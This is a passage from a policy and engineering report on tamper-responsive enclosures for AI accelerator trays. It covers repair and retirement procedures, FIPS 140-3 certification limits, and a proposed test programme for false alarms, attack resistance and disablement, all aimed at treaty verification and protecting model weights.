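The maker usually wants evidence of a fault before it repairs or replaces a part. RDP, an Indian hardware vendor, advises customers to keep test results from the first day, error logs, and failure records tied to serial numbers. It also warns that a GPU tray that has to cross a border for repair can be gone for weeks. *Reverse Supply Chains in Semiconductor / IC Industry*, an anonymous page that draws on an interview, describes Nvidia teams in the United States and Israel that make the first diagnosis and check the warranty claim. The enclosure must be able to export enough of its fault records to satisfy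 the maker. Detailed records of power and temperature could reveal what the owner was computing, so the parties should agree in advance which records may leave the site.

A dead board may still hold secrets in its flash memory or fused keys, because it can't start up to erase them. Encrypting the flash helps only if the key was in the part of the enclosure that stays behind when the board is removed. The verifier should add the board's fused identity to a list of withdrawn devices, so that nobody can use that identity to impersonate a working board.

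An owner could also pretend to return working accelerators for repair and divert them to a secret site. To prevent this, inspectors would test each board in the workshop, seal it in a numbered container, and ask the maker to confirm its arrival. Any board that comes back after repair should go through the same checks as a new one, since it has been out of sight for weeks.

The verifier can also cut open faulty boards to look for hidden changes. This costs almost nothing if the accelerator is dead and out of warranty, compared with $50,000 for a healthy one. However, the sample is not random, because the owner decides which failures to report and would leave out altered accelerators. The verifier should therefore occasionally choose a healthy one as well.

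### Retiring the enclosure

A sealed enclosure reaches the end of its life when too few accelerators still work, when its sensors or batteries near their limits, or when newer chips make it uneconomic. The agreement should name these conditions in advance. Otherwise an owner could retire hardware early so the rules no longer cover it, or keep an enclosure in service after its sensors have become unreliable.

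Accelerators remain useful for a long time. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* cites Google TPUs that were still fully in use after seven or eight years. Monitoring therefore has to continue, even when the chips are in a warehouse, until someone destroys them or moves them into another approved enclosure.

Destroying a million retired accelerators over one year means processing about 2,700 a day. Inspectors would first match each serial number to the register and have the enclosure erase its keys. Technicians would then discharge any capacitors and remove the batteries, because both can cause injuries or fires in a shredder. Only the packages with the processor and memory need shredding in front of witnesses. The metalwork, pipes and power supplies can go to ordinary recycling, which is easier if the designer has limited the potting to a few small areas.

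## Testing a design and judging what exists today

Buyers and treaty parties need proof that an enclosure works before they rely on it. HSM makers usually offer a certificate under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US standard. The certificate is a good starting point, but the standard was written with small modules in mind. An AI enclosure also needs tests of heat, false alarms, repair and resistance to serious attackers.

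### What laboratories check at Levels 3 and 4

A maker sends its module to an accredited laboratory, which tests it and reports to NIST. The top two physical levels differ mainly in how much of the housing must react to tampering. According to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC: A FIPS 140-3 Primer* (2024), a Level 3 module must detect tampering at its removable covers and doors, while a Level 4 module must detect it anywhere on the enclosure. A Level 3 module could therefore miss a hole through a side wall that a Level 4 module should detect. The table adds requirements from two summaries by the testing company atsec, *FIPS 140 3 overview* (2019) and *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024).

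| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where tampering must cause a response | Removable covers and doors | The entire enclosure |
| Openings | Must resist direct probing | Must resist direct probing |
| Tamper-evident seals | Each one identifiable | Each one identifiable |
| Abnormal temperature and voltage | Protective sensors, or a laboratory test | Protective sensors |
| Deliberately induced faults, such as voltage glitches | No requirement | Protection required |

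*FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's additions to the international test methods. A module with protective sensors must measure its temperature and voltage continuously. If either leaves the normal range, the module must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected secrets. At Level 3, a maker can leave out these sensors and have the laboratory test how the module responds outside that range. The laboratory cools the module from its normal temperature until it shuts down or erases its secrets. In a second run, it heats the module from its normal temperature until the same thing happens.

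Two modules with the same certificate can therefore react differently to an overheated room. One switches off and can restart later, while the other erases its keys. The maker has to state its choice and the temperature limits in the module's security policy, so a buyer should read that document as well as the certificate.

The laboratory also checks that hard housings and potting keep their strength at the lowest and highest temperatures of operation, storage and shipping. To test erasure, it triggers the erase command and then tries to use each key. Erasure has to finish before an attacker can get the keys, but Schaffer gives no figure in milliseconds. The maker has to justify its own figure and bears the burden of proof if anything remains unclear.

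### What a certificate does not show about an AI enclosure

None of these requirements specifies how much time, money or skill the attacker has. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, an HSM maker's sales page, describes Level 4 as the only level meant for places where physical security cannot be guaranteed. That description fits a bank branch or a rented server hall. A state with its own laboratories is a much more capable attacker, and Petrie and Aarne think it could probably defeat the best certified devices. They also note that someone has already broken an older IBM module.

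The temperature tests show whether a module fails safely, but not whether it can remove 10 kilowatts of heat while running. A maker could avoid the heat problem by leaving the hot parts out of the certificate, as Private Machines did with the ENFORCER R1, whose certificate requires the enclosed computer to stay off. A buyer of an AI enclosure should require tests run with the accelerators at full load.

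A rack would also be very difficult to document. For every processor inside the boundary, Schaffer requires the maker to identify the software it runs, the memory holding that software and the hardware connected to the processor. The maker must also draw a diagram showing all significant connections and the information each one carries. This is manageable for a card, but a Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, plus switches and network cards, and an outside enclosure maker would need Nvidia's help to describe them.

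The standard protects keys, passwords and similar secrets. It does not require a module to erase 288 gigabytes of model weights or disable a chip. It also treats shutdown and erasure as safe outcomes, so an enclosure that tripped every week could in principle pass. The requirements do not include a test after an enclosure's tenth repair.

Buyers should also check what the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025) lists guidance from September 2025 on reusing evidence from physical security tests. Reuse saves money when a maker changes only software, but a new lid or cooling plate needs new tests. Having a certified chip inside the enclosure doesn't replace testing the enclosure itself. AMD's primer leaves coatings and enclosures to the company that builds its chips into a product.

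### Secret sensors or a published design

Petrie and Aarne counted four Level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, and found little public information about how they resist tampering. They attribute this to the common practice of secrecy in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography. An attacker who knows where a mesh's tracks run can avoid them more easily, whereas a good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works.

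Keeping a design secret forces an attacker to destroy hardware to learn how it works. Suppose an attacker has to ruin 20 trays to locate the sensors. With four accelerators per tray at $50,000 each, that costs $4 million, and someone cheating covertly also has to explain 20 broken trays. Publishing the design would save the attacker most of that expense. Publication is also riskier for enclosures than for software, because developers can fix a flaw in a program with an update, but a weak joint in a mesh stays weak until someone rebuilds the enclosure.

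Secrecy works best against outsiders. The owner of a million accelerators can easily spare 20 trays, and a state that helped to design the enclosure already knows its secrets. The owner also has to worry that a secret circuit from the other side could contain a radio receiver that ruins the chips on command, or a weakness that only its designer can exploit. To check for such flaws, Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the guarantee processor's published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

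Even an open design may not create enough trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. The maker might have altered the silicon at a scale that is hard to see, or swapped one die inside the package. The paper's own system avoids processors that both sides must trust. Each side supplies some of the equipment, and passive optical splitters let the owner see everything the equipment sends to the verifier.

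Enclosure designers could borrow part of this idea by letting each party install its own sensors. Either set could erase the signing key, but disabling the hardware would require both. The owner would still have to accept a rival's equipment beside its accelerators, so that equipment should sit outside the shielding around the chips and have a single output wire that the owner can monitor.

For a treaty, it is better to publish the design and keep only the details of each unit secret. Those details could include a randomly varied mesh layout, the measurements behind a PUF key, or the settings of a radio reflector. Opening one tray would then reveal little about the others. A company protecting its own models has less need for openness, since it chose the maker and has no rival to convince. It should still hire outside experts to examine the full design under a confidentiality agreement.

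### A test programme for an enclosed tray

The table lists proposed tests for an enclosure around a four-GPU Rubin tray. The pass marks are based on the costs, failure rates and threats in the earlier examples. No standard sets them, and a buyer with different needs should change them.

| Test | Scale | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling at full load | An enclosed tray and an open one, side by side for a week at 10 kW | Chips at most 5 K hotter, with at most 0.5% less work done |
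| Cooling failure | Stopped pump and half-blocked filter | Chips protected within one second; keys intact |
| False alarms | 7,750 trays for a year | At most three |
| Maintenance | 60 timed repairs on ten trays | 54 finished within four hours; sensors work after every one |
| Attack | Ten specialists, six months, 20 trays | No stolen keys and no accelerator running outside the rules |
| Disablement | 60 accelerators | None can compute afterwards |
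| Inspection | 300 enclosures chosen at random | All match the approved design |

The cooling test needs an open tray for comparison because a hot chip may slow down to limit its temperature, which then looks acceptable even though the owner is losing computing power. Even a 1 percent slowdown would use up the lowest cost limit that Petrie and Aarne propose for the whole system. Testers should use coolant at 45°C, the warmest that the Rubin system is designed to accept, and repeat the test after a year of dirt and wear. The failure test allows only one second because an uncooled Rubin chip heats up quickly.

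All the tests should use the same version of the hardware, firmware and alarm thresholds. Otherwise a maker could pass the false-alarm test with insensitive sensors and the attack test with sensitive ones.

### How many trays, for how long

The false-alarm test needs the most hardware. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of *λ* per enclosure per year, the chance of seeing none in *T* enclosure-years is

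*e*^(−*λT*).

A design that trips at exactly 0.1 percent a year should have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. Setting *e*^(−0.001*T*) equal to 0.05 gives

*T* = ln(20) / 0.001 ≈ 3,000 enclosure-years.

A six-month trial of 100 trays provides only 50 enclosure-years of data. Even if there were no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6 percent a year.

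However, a trial that permits no false alarms will reject many good designs. The table shows how a longer trial that permits a few false alarms rejects fewer of them. Passing the trial in any row supports the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

| False alarms allowed | Enclosure-years needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
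| 0 | 3,000 | 41% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 58% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 71% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 79% |

The parties have to choose a row before the trial starts, because a maker who could extend the trial after each alarm would get several chances to pass a bad design.

Nobody will buy 7,750 trays only to test their lids, so the trial has to use trays that are already in service. The sensors and alarm circuit would operate normally, but their output would go to a recorder instead of the circuits that erase keys or ruin chips, so a false alarm would lead only to an inspection. The trays would not yet be secure, so the owner should not use them to meet a treaty commitment or to hold an especially valuable model.

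A fleet of 100,000 accelerators has 25,000 such trays and would accumulate 3,000 enclosure-years in 44 days. That is enough data for the formula, but 44 days is too short to reveal weak batteries, ageing glue or the effects of a humid summer, so the trial should last at least a year. It should also include several halls, because the formula does not cover failures that set off all the enclosures in a hall at once.

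Makers can look for heat-related faults sooner by testing dummy enclosures with electric heaters inside. A dummy that warms and cools every 15 minutes completes about 35,000 cycles a year, while a tray that runs ten jobs a day completes 3,650. About 310 dummies would therefore provide as many cycles in a year as 3,000 working trays. The dummies help find a bad design early, but they don't age a battery ten times as fast.

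### Repairs with hidden changes

Technicians who did not design the enclosure should carry out the timed repairs. They would open and reseal each of the ten trays six times, with new sensor measurements and new keys each time. If 5 percent of accelerators fail each year, a four-GPU tray would need opening about once in five years, so six openings should expose worn connectors and damaged seals. After each repair, testers would simulate a break-in to check every mesh section, then run the tray for a month to see whether the repair had made false alarms more likely.

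The drills can also test the inspectors. In 20 of the 60 repairs, a separate team would secretly alter the tray, for example by replacing a harmless part with a marked copy. If the inspectors found five of the 20 changes, the organisers could be 95 percent confident that the inspectors would find more than about 10 percent of similar ones. That is well above the 2 percent that would be enough to expose almost any owner who needed to alter 250 trays.

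Petrie and Aarne want a similar combination of outside attack testing and usability testing, under conditions close to real use. Usability matters because tired staff will skip a procedure that takes too long, and an attacker can exploit the skipped step.

### What a failed attack proves

The attack team should get the complete design, the maintenance instructions and spare trays for practice, since a state would probably obtain all of these. It should attack running trays, unplugged trays and newly repaired trays. The maker should not choose or supervise the team, and the team's fee should not depend on the result.

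If all 20 final attempts fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and even that figure applies only to the methods the team tried. Ten people working for six months put in five person-years, while the attacker in the SL5 draft has 1,000 experts for years, or 2,000 person-years if they work for two. Passing the test would rule out weaknesses that a small expert team can find, but a treaty party would need much more than that.

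The cost of repeating an attack may be more informative than whether the team succeeds once. If the team gets in, it should try the same method on ten fresh trays and record the hours spent, equipment used and accelerators ruined. For a treaty, one reasonable minimum is that opening each tray costs more than the $200,000 of hardware inside, so that cheating is at least as expensive as buying the chips again. Protection against theft needs a stricter standard, because a single stolen AI model may be worth far more than the tray.

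States will also want their own laboratories to try to defeat the enclosure. The side that fears cheating wants to find every flaw and have it fixed, but an owner planning to cheat would keep quiet about a flaw it found. An owner's report that its experts failed to defeat the enclosure is therefore weak evidence, and the other side has to test trays itself.

The disablement test uses up accelerators, because testers have to trigger the response and then try to get any part of the chip working. If all 60 accelerators tested are ruined, the survival rate is probably below 5 percent, which could still leave up to 50,000 usable chips in a fleet of a million. Showing a rate below 1 percent would take about 300 accelerators, or $15 million at the assumed price. Accelerators that operators have withdrawn for memory faults would be cheaper and often suitable, since their processors may still work.

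For the final inspection, the parties should choose which serial numbers to inspect in a way that neither can influence. The coin-flip protocol in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* would work. Each side commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the combination determines the sample. Inspectors would cut open the walls, X-ray the joints and compare the tamper circuit with the approved drawings. If 300 samples all match, fewer than 1 percent of the enclosures are likely to differ in a way the inspectors can recognise.

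Inspectors should take these samples before anyone installs the accelerators. An enclosure would cost $2,000–4,000, or 1–2 percent of the cost of a $200,000 tray, so destroying 300 would cost about $1 million. The attack and disablement tests would add roughly $9 million, including staff. The total of about $10 million is 0.2 percent of the cost of a $5 billion fleet, which is a small amount to spend to find a serious flaw before deployment.

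### What exists in December 2026

No one appears to have published a test of a tamper-responsive enclosure around a kilowatt-class accelerator. The nearest is the ten-day radio experiment on a running, ordinary air-cooled Dell server, which Shaygan Tabar and colleagues describe as a test under real-world conditions. The experiment measured detection but did not erase keys or disable a chip. AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips are not yet available, even as samples.

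TamperSec is developing physical enclosures for AI hardware, intended to protect model weights and to stop people from disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. It has advertised for engineers to design sensor layers and conductive tracks, so its approach probably includes some kind of mesh. There seem to be no published results on the enclosures' cooling, false alarms or resistance to attack. A buyer should ask TamperSec for a full-load demonstration and an independent attack report before treating its enclosure as a finished product.

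Private Machines has a successor to the ENFORCER R1, the ENFORCER R2. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025) lists the module as "Review Pending" under FIPS 140-3 on 7 and 8 September 2025, meaning a laboratory had submitted its results and NIST had not yet begun its review. The record doesn't give a security level, and it is unclear whether NIST has approved the module since. Approval would be good news for anyone who needs a protected key store or a small computer, but it would provide little evidence about a Rubin tray unless the tests had included a similar amount of heat.

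Government guidance has not filled the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, does not discuss tamper-responsive enclosures and mentions "physical infrastructure tampering" only in passing, as a risk of sharing equipment among customers. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, site perimeter, cooling controls and staff to a separate project. It recommends confidential computing to protect data from data centre operators and others, although that technology is weak against physical attack.

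Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centres lack established security standards. Public comment on their draft closed on 25 September 2026. In the final version, they could at least explain when confidential computing needs physical protection and refer buyers to suitable tests.

Most published development estimates are for easier or broader projects than a tamper-responsive enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting seals, locks and cameras to show tampering would take 2 to 10 person-years, or five months to two years for a team of five. They wanted usable results within one to three years of April 2025. They give no estimate for a tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand attack by a state, and thought governments with access to classified research might be better placed to judge whether one is feasible. They expected companies to develop stronger tamper resistance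 commercially to protect model weights.

The enclosure is also only part of the system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing an open guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years, and that the whole research programme would cost $10–100 million. By comparison, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a small team should be able to demonstrate its network monitoring device in a few months. That device would need guards and could not stop an open breach, but it could be ready for trials much sooner.

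Ansari classifies computing meters built into AI hardware as needing research because they lack working prototypes. This includes versions that rely on a guarantee processor in a protected enclosure. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the meters, which would then take 4 years to spread widely. If that work began now, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A retrofitted tray enclosure could arrive earlier, but no maker has yet shown a working tray to test, so a year-long false-alarm trial alone would push its approval to 2028 or later.
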